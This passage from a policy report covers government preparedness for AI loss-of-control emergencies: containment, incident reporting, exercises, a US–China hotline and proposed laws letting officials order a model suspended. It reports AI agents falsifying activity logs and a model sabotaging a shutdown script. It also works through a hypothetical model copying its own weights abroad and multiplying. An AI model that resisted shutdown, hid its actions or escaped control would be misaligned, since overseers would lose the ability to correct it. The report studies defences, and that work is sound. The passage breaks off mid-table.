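Developers' safety frameworks handle escalation differently, and Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The incident regime proposed in 2025 would require developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency could then coordinate containment.

Alerting the government to an AI emergency currently depends a lot on personal contacts. Altman can reach cabinet secretaries directly, but an engineer who finds something alarming at night cannot. For major cyberattacks, a 2016 presidential directive at least divides the work among agencies: the FBI leads the investigation; CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, helps victims; and the intelligence agencies help identify who was responsible. A runaway model would fall partly under all of these agencies and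 also under CAISI, which understands models best but has no emergency role.

### Containment, recovery and investigation

Gruetzemacher lists five things an AI system needs to operate on a global scale: data centres, networks, power, robots and factories. Responders can contain the system by cutting off one or more of these. The right method depends on whether the system is working against the responders.

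Some losses of control would be accidental. For example, automated systems at several companies might react to one another faster than people can follow, using up a shared resource. For such accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic interruptions that are set up in advance and easy to reset. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall too far. Circuit breakers are cheap, and companies could install them now.

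An adversarial AI system would adapt to whatever responders did, so responders would need to plan a series of increasingly drastic steps. They would first isolate particular machines, then shut down networks and data centres, and as a last resort cut off electricity, accepting severe damage to prevent worse. They would also have to find and remove hidden copies of the system before restoring service, because otherwise it could start again.

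Cloud companies could act fastest, since they can disconnect a customer in minutes. They would need to know which customer to disconnect, and they might first want legal protection in case that customer turned out to be innocent.

Recovery usually takes much longer than containment. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Russian military hackers had aimed at Ukraine, disabled the shipping company Maersk within hours. Maersk took about ten days to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers, and only managed it because a power cut in Ghana had left one office offline with an intact copy of essential data. Government systems may be harder to restore. POST, the UK Parliament's science office, notes that in 2024, 28% of the British public sector's IT consisted of outdated systems that officials rated as risky.

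The United States is less prepared to investigate incidents than it used to be. From 2022, a Cyber Safety Review Board of officials and outside experts investigated major hacks and published its findings, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. AI has no equivalent of the federal board that investigates air crashes. After the July attack, METR and Redwood Research could examine only what OpenAI let them see.

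### The bodies that would respond

In January 2025, CISA published the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. It describes what companies should voluntarily tell the agency about attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them, and what the agency will do with the information. The playbook would help after a criminal tampered with a bank's AI system, but it isn't a plan for stopping a model that has escaped. CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

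California's reports go to a cybersecurity centre within Cal OES, which has long coordinated fire crews, hospitals and utilities. That experience would be valuable if an AI-enabled attack cut off power or water, but Cal OES's published role in AI is only to receive reports.

Britain assigns each type of crisis to a lead department, and when several departments are involved, ministers meet in the Cabinet Office's briefing rooms, known as COBR. A Cabinet Office minister said in February 2026 that the science department's risk register includes loss of control of AI, in an answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Another MP asked how the government coordinates preparation for it across departments. According to Parallel Parliament, the science minister's reply in March began with the AI Security Institute's research into whether models could evade human control.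 That research helps the government detect a loss of control and judge its severity, but researchers don't run an emergency response.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the government lacks the powers needed to intervene in an AI crisis. *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes the think tank's remedy as a framework modelled on Britain's biological security strategy. The government would collect information about threats, require precautions, regularly test the response with the leading AI companies, and have legal power to direct those companies during an incident. Ministers say they will legislate where evidence shows serious gaps, according to Parallel Parliament, but in this case the evidence might be an emergency they could not control.

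People also disagree about whether one department should lead. A witness defending the existing system to the UK Parliament argued that concentrating everything in one place could leave the country able to handle only one crisis at a time. That is a fair point about floods and epidemics, which experienced departments already handle. But in an AI emergency, the science department would have to lead hospitals, police and power companies that it rarely deals with.

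In the EU, the AI Office supervises developers and receives their incident reports. Member states remain responsible for most of the emergency response, with help from the EU's disaster and cybersecurity networks. As a result, the people who understand the model work for different institutions than those who can send help.

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) interprets this as a sign that the authorities take catastrophic risks seriously. The listing gives officials a reason to work out how to respond to such incidents, but it doesn't show that anyone has done so.

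### How ready are 24 countries?

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August. Each indicator is based on several yes-or-no questions, 130 in all. Researchers answered yes if they found suitable public evidence, and the pattern of answers determined which of five tiers a country fell into, from D (lowest) to S (highest). The top two tiers count as "relatively stable arrangements".

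Six questions were about emergency response: whether an emergency plan covers AI, whether agencies have arrangements for coordinating, and whether the country has held an exercise with an AI scenario since 2024, handled a real incident, reviewed an incident afterwards, and recorded the recovery of a system. To reach the second-highest tier, a country needs the plan, either an exercise or a real incident, and one of the other three.

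| Capability | Share of countries with "relatively stable arrangements" |
|---|---|
| Identifying and monitoring risks | 16 of 24 |
| Emergency response, recovery and review | Around 40% |
| Sharing information and holding exercises across borders | 7 of 24 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 of 24 |

The pattern is believable, since watching for risks is easier than organising a response. But the scores are only a rough guide to readiness. A country can reach the top tier for emergency response without ever holding an exercise, and a useless plan counts as much as a good one. The scores also exclude secret plans and general cybersecurity rules that do not mention AI, so a country with an excellent cyber emergency service could score badly.

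The World Internet Conference is based in Beijing, and the writing team came from Chinese institutions. Readers can't check whether that affected the judgments about particular countries, because the published results don't include country totals or rankings.

### What exercises have found

CISA tested its playbook in 2024 with two discussion exercises about attacks on AI systems. About 50 specialists attended the first, at a Microsoft office in Virginia. About 150 people joined the second, in San Francisco, which used a scenario of an AI security incident at a financial company.

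RAND has rehearsed a much worse emergency in a two-hour exercise, which it ran four times starting in spring 2025 and describes in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Participants played the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. In the first half, they learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world and seizing factories. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

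In the first half, participants could not decide how to respond because they did not know who the attacker was. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks immediately, which they could hardly seek while preparing for that conflict. They still identified some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, including protecting military communications and critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres.

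The exercise also exposed more practical gaps. In the first half, participants wanted to shut down the most vulnerable machines, but they did not know which machines these were or whether the government could shut them down. In the second half, one group realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet systems it planned to use to coordinate. Groups that discussed the public's role disagreed about whether to ask citizens to destroy infected machines or leave them alone. Everyone wanted a plan and believed the government had not done the thinking needed to write one.

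Four different groups ran into much the same problems, so the exercise is some evidence of how officials would respond to such an attack. It gives no evidence of how likely an attack is, because its designers decided what the agents could do. RAND plans further runs in which players can identify the attacker quickly, which would show how much that ability helps.

Exercises help only if someone acts on the results. In 2016 Britain rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that its plans were inadequate. It had not finished carrying out most of the recommendations when Covid-19 arrived.

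### An escape, hour by hour

This scenario is invented, but it uses the laws and institutions of December 2026. A developer in California is testing an unreleased model's hacking ability on a Friday night. The model's weights take up one terabyte, so copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours.

| Hours since escape | What happens | Where the response stalls |
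|---|---|---|
| 0 | Agents in the test find a route to the internet and begin copying the model's weights to a rented server abroad | Logs record the transfer, but nobody is reading them |
| 3 | The copy is complete and running | An alarm reports unusual traffic; the engineer on call assumes it is a backup |
| 10 | Two hospitals in Ohio and a port in the Netherlands report break-ins | American and Dutch authorities open separate cases and have no reason to contact an AI developer |
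| 14 | The developer's security team discovers the copying and suspects a spy | It reports a theft to the FBI, so nobody looks for a running model |
| 22 | Engineers read the logs and see that the model copied itself | Lawyers advise that California's law may not require a report, because nobody has been hurt |
| 27 | The chief executive telephones the commerce secretary | Four agencies each have part of the job, and no plan names a leader |
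| 34 | Investigators trace copies to cloud companies in Malaysia and China | The Malaysian company disconnects its customer; officials have no agreed channel for asking China |

The government learns what really happened 27 hours after the escape, but the developer itself doesn't know for the first 22 hours. A shorter legal deadline would therefore save little time unless the developer also monitored its tests more closely.

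If the model can spread, delay makes it harder to contain. If one copy at hour 3 doubled every six hours, there would be 16 copies at hour 27 and 256 at hour 51. Growth would probably slow before then, because each copy of a frontier model needs a server full of expensive chips, which has to be paid for or stolen without anyone noticing. This gives responders an advantage they lack against ordinary malware, which runs on any laptop. For example, cloud companies could look for new customers renting unusually powerful machines.

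Some of the best remedies are mundane, such as limiting how fast data can leave a network. If the developer had limited outgoing traffic from its test network to ten megabits per second, copying the weights would have taken about nine days, and the engineers would have had the whole weekend to notice. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025. A capable model might find a way around them, but they would be one more control it had to defeat. At hour 10, CISA could have asked every frontier developer whether it had lost track of any agents. At hour 14, AI specialists on a hotline might have asked whether the thief was human.

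### A red phone to Beijing

Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework addresses the last stall in the scenario. It proposes "a secure channel with China like the Soviet era red phone" (quoted by MeriTalk) for incidents or failures of control that could threaten either country or international security. Participants in all four RAND exercises wanted something similar.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the original hotline, a teleprinter link, in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, American officials had needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters. Software can do damage far faster. In January 2003, the Slammer worm infected most of the world's vulnerable computers within about ten minutes, too quickly for a call between governments to have stopped it.

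A hotline would be more useful for preventing mistaken retaliation. If an American model were attacking Chinese power stations, Chinese officials might well assume that the US government had launched the attack. An early warning from Washington, with technical details that helped Chinese engineers block the attack, would make it easier for them to believe that it hadn't. But the warning would also reveal an American company's failure and perhaps some of its secrets, so US officials would be tempted to wait until they were certain.

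Experience with China suggests that getting officials to answer the line is harder than installing it. After an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, US diplomats struggled for hours to reach a Chinese official by telephone. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. An AI channel would work better if technical staff on both sides used it regularly for minor incidents and the governments had agreed beforehand what evidence to send.

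Governments can prepare some cooperation without a treaty. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests that existing institutions write protocols they can activate on their own. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI, and the UN's technology office could write procedures for incidents that cross borders. These measures would help with a market crash or an attack on a hospital, but they would help less in a confrontation between the United States and China, when each government would want to hear from the other directly.

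### Is recovery planning useless against the worst cases?

Some of the people who fear AI most think governments should put their money and attention into preventing anyone from building a system far more capable than people, rather than into planning for recovery. If such a system escaped and could not be stopped, they argue, nobody would be able to restore servers or hold an inquiry.

Gruetzemacher partly agrees. The paper uses the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, which covers cases where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible, and accepts that a response plan is useless in the impossible cases. But it argues that preparation can make it possible to regain control in some cases where it otherwise would not be. For example, power stations could have physical shutdown switches that only people can operate, and robots could have hardware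 that prevents them from acting without cryptographic authorisation. These measures rely on physical and mathematical limits, so their designers would not have to outthink the AI.

This is convincing for a system that has only software to work with. It is less convincing for one that can persuade, bribe or threaten the person beside the switch, although each attempt would risk discovery. Gruetzemacher also suggests that strong defences might deter a hostile AI from attempting a takeover. That is more speculative because it depends on how the system weighs its chances.

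The paper's stronger argument is that a president who believes cutting off electricity will kill thousands of patients may hesitate until it is too late. Stocks of food and medicine and reliable backup power for hospitals would reduce that harm and make a drastic order easier to give. They would also help after an ordinary cyberattack or a storm.

The objection also assumes that responders will know which kind of case they face. At hour 3 of the scenario, nobody could tell whether the escape would end in a few stolen files or something much worse, and quick containment would be the best response either way. Most emergencies will probably be recoverable. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, warns that damaging AI incidents may become persistent as agents spread through the economy, and a country that recovers badly from each one would suffer the consequences repeatedly.

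Planning for recovery could do harm if it leads a government to allow riskier tests in the mistaken belief that it can contain an escaped model. This is a reason to spend first on monitoring developers' tests, protecting model weights and limiting outgoing network traffic, because these measures make an unrecoverable escape less likely and other emergencies less damaging.

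## When could a government order a model stopped?

An emergency order is a time-limited government command to suspend or restrict an AI model. If a law provided only for such orders, a developer would not have to wait for approval, as it would under a licence, and could release a model immediately and keep selling it until officials found a danger. By contrast, the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require a developer to give the National Security Agency access to a powerful new model before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate the model, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk. An emergency order can also stop a model that a regulator has already approved, which is useful because people keep finding ways around a model's safeguards after release.

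An emergency order applies to a named model for a limited time, while a pause would apply to every model above some level of capability, including models that no one had shown to be dangerous.

Congress has never passed a law on stopping AI models, so in June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models. Several proposals would explicitly give the government the power to order a model stopped, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act sets out the procedure in the most detail.

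### The FRONTIER Act's procedure

Section 8 of the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A referral from a developer's verifier could prompt an order, but the Secretary would not need one. The procedure has five steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
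2. The developer has ten days to apply for a hearing. Commerce must hand over the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the application.
3. To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. This requires a written finding with facts and reasons. If Commerce has published methods for assessing such risks, it must also apply them to the model and attach the results.
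4. The final order lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington and then appeal. The order remains in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

| Day | Latest date for each step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
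| 3 | Congress receives a copy |
| 10 | The developer applies for a hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary decides an application made on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

Without a renewal, the two orders can therefore last at most 135 days. A developer can shorten this slightly by applying early, because the provisional order also lapses seven days after the decision on a hearing. If the developer applies on day 1 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, the provisional order ends on day 38 and the final order by day 128. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order without materially different facts. But the bill does not limit the number of renewals, so a model could stay off the market for years if the Secretary kept finding that the danger remained.

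The Secretary could restrict a model without shutting it down completely, by barring certain users or uses, or by forbidding anyone to run it without a specified safeguard. After the July attack on Hugging Face, for example, an order could have let OpenAI continue its hacking tests only on machines with no route to the internet. Each order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the imminent risk has passed. By default, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. This stops a developer from evading the order by retraining the model slightly and releasing it under another name.

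The maximum civil penalty is $10 million per violation per day. A developer that ignored a provisional order for its full 45 days could owe $450 million for a single violation. For the richest developers, the criminal penalties are probably a stronger deterrent, because an executive who willfully directs a violation could go to prison for up to ten years.

### How much does the procedure restrain the Secretary?

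The government bears the burden of proof only at the hearing, which takes place inside the Commerce Department and may be run by an officer the Secretary chooses. In court, the developer has to show that a final order was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges applying that test usually defer to the agency on technical questions.

A court could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except to hear a claim that section 8 or the Secretary's authority under the act is unconstitutional. The Secretary could therefore keep a model offline for 45 days, let the order lapse and never have to defend the evidence before a judge. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so under this procedure they could have ended before the company even got a hearing decision. One reason to delay court review is that a judge might suspend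 an order while reading the evidence and leave a dangerous model running. But Congress could avoid that risk and still allow review earlier, after ten days, say, by keeping the order in force until the court ruled.

The procedure would still have given Anthropic more than it got in June, because Commerce would have had to describe the danger. The bill's definition covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available". Anthropic found that eight other models could perform the exploit task that had caused the concern. The Secretary would have had to explain why Fable 5's help with that task threatened 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

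Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt. Officials could probably avoid this rule by giving a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign intelligence services.

How often the Secretary could use the power depends on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Suppose a model on sale can help a beginner make a biological weapon, but officials know of nobody who is trying. The risk is arguably already present, because someone could start tomorrow, but a court might require evidence of an attempt. Congress should specify which interpretation it intends, because the narrower one would make the power nearly useless against secret misuse, while the broader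 one would make it a general power to recall dangerous models.

Section 8 does not require the Secretary to act, even after a verifier's warning. The Secretary answers to the president, and WLRN reports that in September Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". The Secretary would also need staff who could assess a model within hours. The LessWrong post *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for barely setting up the office that would do this work.

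Rep. Trahan's November revision keeps a power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. Its main reported changes concern other matters, such as protecting stronger state laws. But Broadband Breakfast reports that the full text had not been released as of 29 November, so the 45-day and 90-day limits might change.

### Who decides, and on what proof?

Anthropic's draft bill, the AEGIS Act, would require a court order to suspend a model. The Commerce Department could request one from the federal district court in Washington, and no other federal agency or official could suspend a model, according to CNA. The government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the FRONTIER Act's scale, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control, whereas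 the FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* says reporters objected that this threshold is high and that a company subject to the law wrote it. Because the threshold applies to risk, a judge could act before anyone was hurt. But the government would need evidence that a very large harm was plausible and close, and it might have none for a dangerous model that nobody had misused yet.

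Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the draft's critics in October. He wrote that Anthropic wants Commerce to be able to ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, with an independent evaluator's assessment supporting the request. This is broader than the reported text, because a model can be dangerous and badly protected when no disaster is imminent. Cimino added that the draft leaves out some measures Anthropic would like to see passed. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that companies circulate the bill they are asking for, so the draft suggests that Anthropic would accept a compromise Mowshowitz considers unacceptable.

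Going to a judge can be quick, since federal courts can already issue a temporary restraining order within hours without hearing the other side. The order can last up to 14 days. Commerce would have more difficulty assembling evidence quickly enough, especially if it had to wait for an evaluator's assessment. After the June restrictions, Anthropic has an obvious interest in requiring a judge's approval, but those restrictions are also a good argument for the requirement.

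Senate negotiators were considering a different arrangement in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that their draft would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and that the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. This duty could give officials grounds to act before a danger became imminent, but the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

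The talks involved the majority leader, John Thune, the Commerce Committee's chair, Ted Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. Six days later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) said the chance of action before the midterm elections was essentially gone.

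The SAFE AI Act would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department halt a dangerous model. The bill would hold models to federal safety standards, so the regulator might be able to stop a model for failing to meet one, without proving that a disaster was close. That would make the power easier to use than the one in section 8, but also easier to misuse if officials wrote vague standards.

The EU already has a power of this kind. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The law calls the measure a request, but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Its enforcement powers over these models took effect in August 2026. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission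 can make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. Article 93 sets no minimum number of casualties and no expiry date. But it is narrower than section 8 in that it covers only models on the EU market, so the Commission could withdraw a model from European customers but could not stop a Californian company from training its successor.

| Law or proposal | Who decides | What the government must show |
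|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary determination is enough for the first 45 days |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of similar scale from three listed causes |
| Senate draft (September) | The government, subject to challenge in court | That the model is unsafe; details unsettled |
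| SAFE AI Act | New Commerce Department regulator | That the model is dangerous, probably by reference to federal standards |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | That the system can cause catastrophic harm |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | That the measure is necessary and appropriate |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

An order achieves little if the developer can't reliably carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require covered developers to stay technically able to slow, suspend or fully shut down their systems. No law currently requires this, according to Rep. Lieu's office (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Homeland Security could order any of these steps, depending on how serious the incident was. Developers would also have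 to preserve forensic records, which would help investigators in cases like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their activity logs.

A shutdown mechanism has to work even if the model interferes with it. In tests published in 2025 by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown. A developer can avoid this problem by cutting off the servers with controls the model cannot reach, but this becomes harder as companies let AI agents manage their computer systems. The mechanism would also be a target for attackers, who could use it to cut off every customer at once.

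Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compares shutdown controls to the brakes that let cars go fast. He expects developers with good controls to release products sooner and win more customers. If he is right, large developers already have a commercial reason to build such controls, and the bill would mainly affect those that neglect them.

The bill's coverage is narrow. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and, where an operator offers the system to others, that operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If officials treated each model as a separate system, a new one would have no earnings from the previous year and might not be covered at launch. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when the Commerce Department intervened.

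Rep. Lieu's bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, although his office presents the bill as a response to it. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. The July attack began in such a test and involved an unreleased model. Lieu could fix this by covering any incident that affects computers outside the test, wherever it started.

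This bill and the July FRONTIER text would conflict if both passed. Under section 8, no other law could authorise a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly mentioned section 8. Without that mention, Homeland Security would lose much of its new power, and in an emergency the two departments might argue about which could give the order.

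### What can an order do about a model that has already spread?

Shutdown orders work best on a model that runs only on its developer's servers. The developer can disconnect every user, as Anthropic did in June, and AI agents that depend on those servers stop too. But any ordinary malware the agents have left on other people's computers keeps running, and responders have to find and remove it.

Tracking AI agents would make them easier to stop. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Gottheimer and Lawler announced in September, would have NIST, the federal standards agency, develop ways to discover and control agents. NIST's guidelines would cover how organisations keep track of agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do, according to WLRN.

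If someone has stolen a model's weights, an order to the developer does not stop the thief from using them. The FRONTIER Act's orders bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them in the restricted activity, so they would not bind a thief working alone. Officials would have to use computer-crime law and ask cloud companies and foreign governments for help. An order could still make the developer stop using its own copy until it had fixed the weakness that let the thief in, but only if continued use posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

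Open weights pose a similar difficulty. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted them publicly, and Meta's takedown requests did not stop people from sharing them. An emergency order issued after an open release could stop the developer from distributing more copies. It might also bind a website that knew about the order and was distributing the model together with the developer. But it would not bind people who had already downloaded the weights and were using them independently.

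The government therefore has to act before an open release, but it may have no warning. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the July FRONTIER text requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model before or when it deploys the model, so a developer could post the report and the weights in the same hour. Requiring a few weeks' notice for open-weight releases would give the Secretary time to issue an order, but would also delay many harmless models. Section 8 also applies only to models above 10²⁶ operations, so the government could not use it to stop the release of a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous.

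A model that runs entirely on its developer's servers can also be hard to stop if hospitals, banks or power companies depend on it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Suddenly shutting down a widely used AI model could do similar damage, so a Secretary might hesitate to order it. A shutdown can also remove a tool people need for defence. The June order cut off vetted partners that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software.

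Partial orders reduce this problem. The Secretary could block new customers while letting hospitals keep their access, or set a timetable that gave hospitals a few days to switch. Such orders are reasonable when the danger comes from criminals misusing a public service. But if the model itself is sabotaging the systems it runs, the hospitals still using it are the most exposed.

Essential services can make a complete shutdown less harmful by preparing to work without any one model. EU law already requires banks and insurers to have exit plans for the technology suppliers that support their critical functions. Governments could extend this duty to hospitals and utilities that use AI, and have them practise by switching the model off for an hour. A second supplier would help only if its product ran on a different model, and a hospital may not know which model a product uses unless its contract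 requires the supplier to disclose it.

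## What can partnerships between governments and AI companies achieve?

An emergency order is useful only if officials learn that a model is dangerous, and the people most likely to notice first work for its developer. Companies have the models, most of the engineers who understand them, and records of how people use them. Governments have classified knowledge, such as which power networks foreign spies have already entered or what a terrorist group still needs to learn before it can make a pathogen. They also have legal authority and can bring rival companies together. In a partnership, the two sides pool some of these resources without a law requiring it.

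Companies can let government staff test their models, exchange information about threats, help others fix weaknesses before attackers find them, or promise to take specific precautions, but they can stop doing any of these things.

### Testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American testing agreements in August 2024. According to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*, the agreements gave the AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, access to new models before and after release. The institute would assess each model's capabilities and risks and suggest improvements. Its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute, had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with the Americans. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the Commerce Department in May 2026.

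Government testers can help AI companies find flaws in their products. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could take control of that computer in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. British testers sent the company more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse.

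OpenAI had a strong reason to fix a flaw that endangered its own customers. An agreement is less reliable when testers think a company should delay a profitable model, because it gives them no power to require a delay. Since June 2026, however, developers have had to consider that the Commerce Department might restrict a model by other means.

CAISI has no formal authorisation from Congress (FedScoop, *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*), so an administration could shrink or close it fairly easily. The June 2026 House draft would have written CAISI into law and authorised $100 million a year for it through 2029, roughly what OpenAI takes in every day.

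### Sharing information about threats

AI companies have commercial reasons to hide their failures from each other. Their lawyers also worry about American antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade. A meeting about which of their models are too dangerous to sell could look like the start of such an agreement.

The main channel for such exchanges is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum also publishes technical guidance on safety frameworks. Outsiders see little of what members tell each other, so they can't easily judge how much members share.

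Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides want to reduce the legal risk. Their Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which they introduced on 23 July 2026, is mainly a response to distillation, in which a foreign laboratory sends an American model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. According to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), the bill would create a legal exemption for two activities:

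- sharing information in good faith, exclusively to prevent, investigate or reduce an AI security risk;
- agreeing to delay or limit the deployment of high-risk models, exclusively to reduce such risks and after giving written notice.

Companies could do either of these through the Frontier Model Forum, CAISI or the National Security Agency's AI Security Center. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction against companies that abused the exemption. The House cosponsors include Trahan and Obernolte. Google is the only frontier developer among the endorsers that Schiff's office lists.

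The exemption for delays could be the more important one. A developer alarmed by its own tests can hold back a model today, but it risks a lawsuit if it first asks a rival to do the same. Plaintiffs have already sued over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

An agreement to delay new models also suits companies that are earning money from their existing ones. The word "exclusively" in the bill is meant to rule out this profit motive, but a delay can reduce both danger and competition, and a court would have trouble separating the two aims. Written notice at least leaves a record of what the companies said they were doing. A time limit on each agreement would help, since an injunction might come only after months of reduced competition.

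### Joint defence

In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to Mythos. The aim was to let defenders find and repair flaws in their software before similar models became common.

Fixing flaws usually takes longer than finding them. Many maintainers of open-source software are volunteers, and a model can produce reports much faster than they can check them. Attackers with a comparable model may find the same flaws before maintainers fix them.

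On 27 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others called for a broader effort, warning in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face attack (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Some signatories were therefore asking hospitals and water companies to prepare quickly for a danger that their own products had increased.

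Governments can help repair software flaws, which is slower than finding them. Trump's June order told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form a clearinghouse where they and willing companies would find flaws and work out repairs, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. The June House draft would also have let CISA pay maintainers of widely used open-source software to fix and audit it, according to FedScoop. If repairs are what holds defenders back, paying maintainers would probably do more good than building another model that finds flaws.

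### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The most prominent negotiated commitment is the accord that Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to use the term the same day. Microsoft and Amazon signed earlier safety pledges but not this accord.

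The one-page text describes four layers of control. On 3 December, officials met the companies and set dates for each layer, according to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Layer | What the company promises | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
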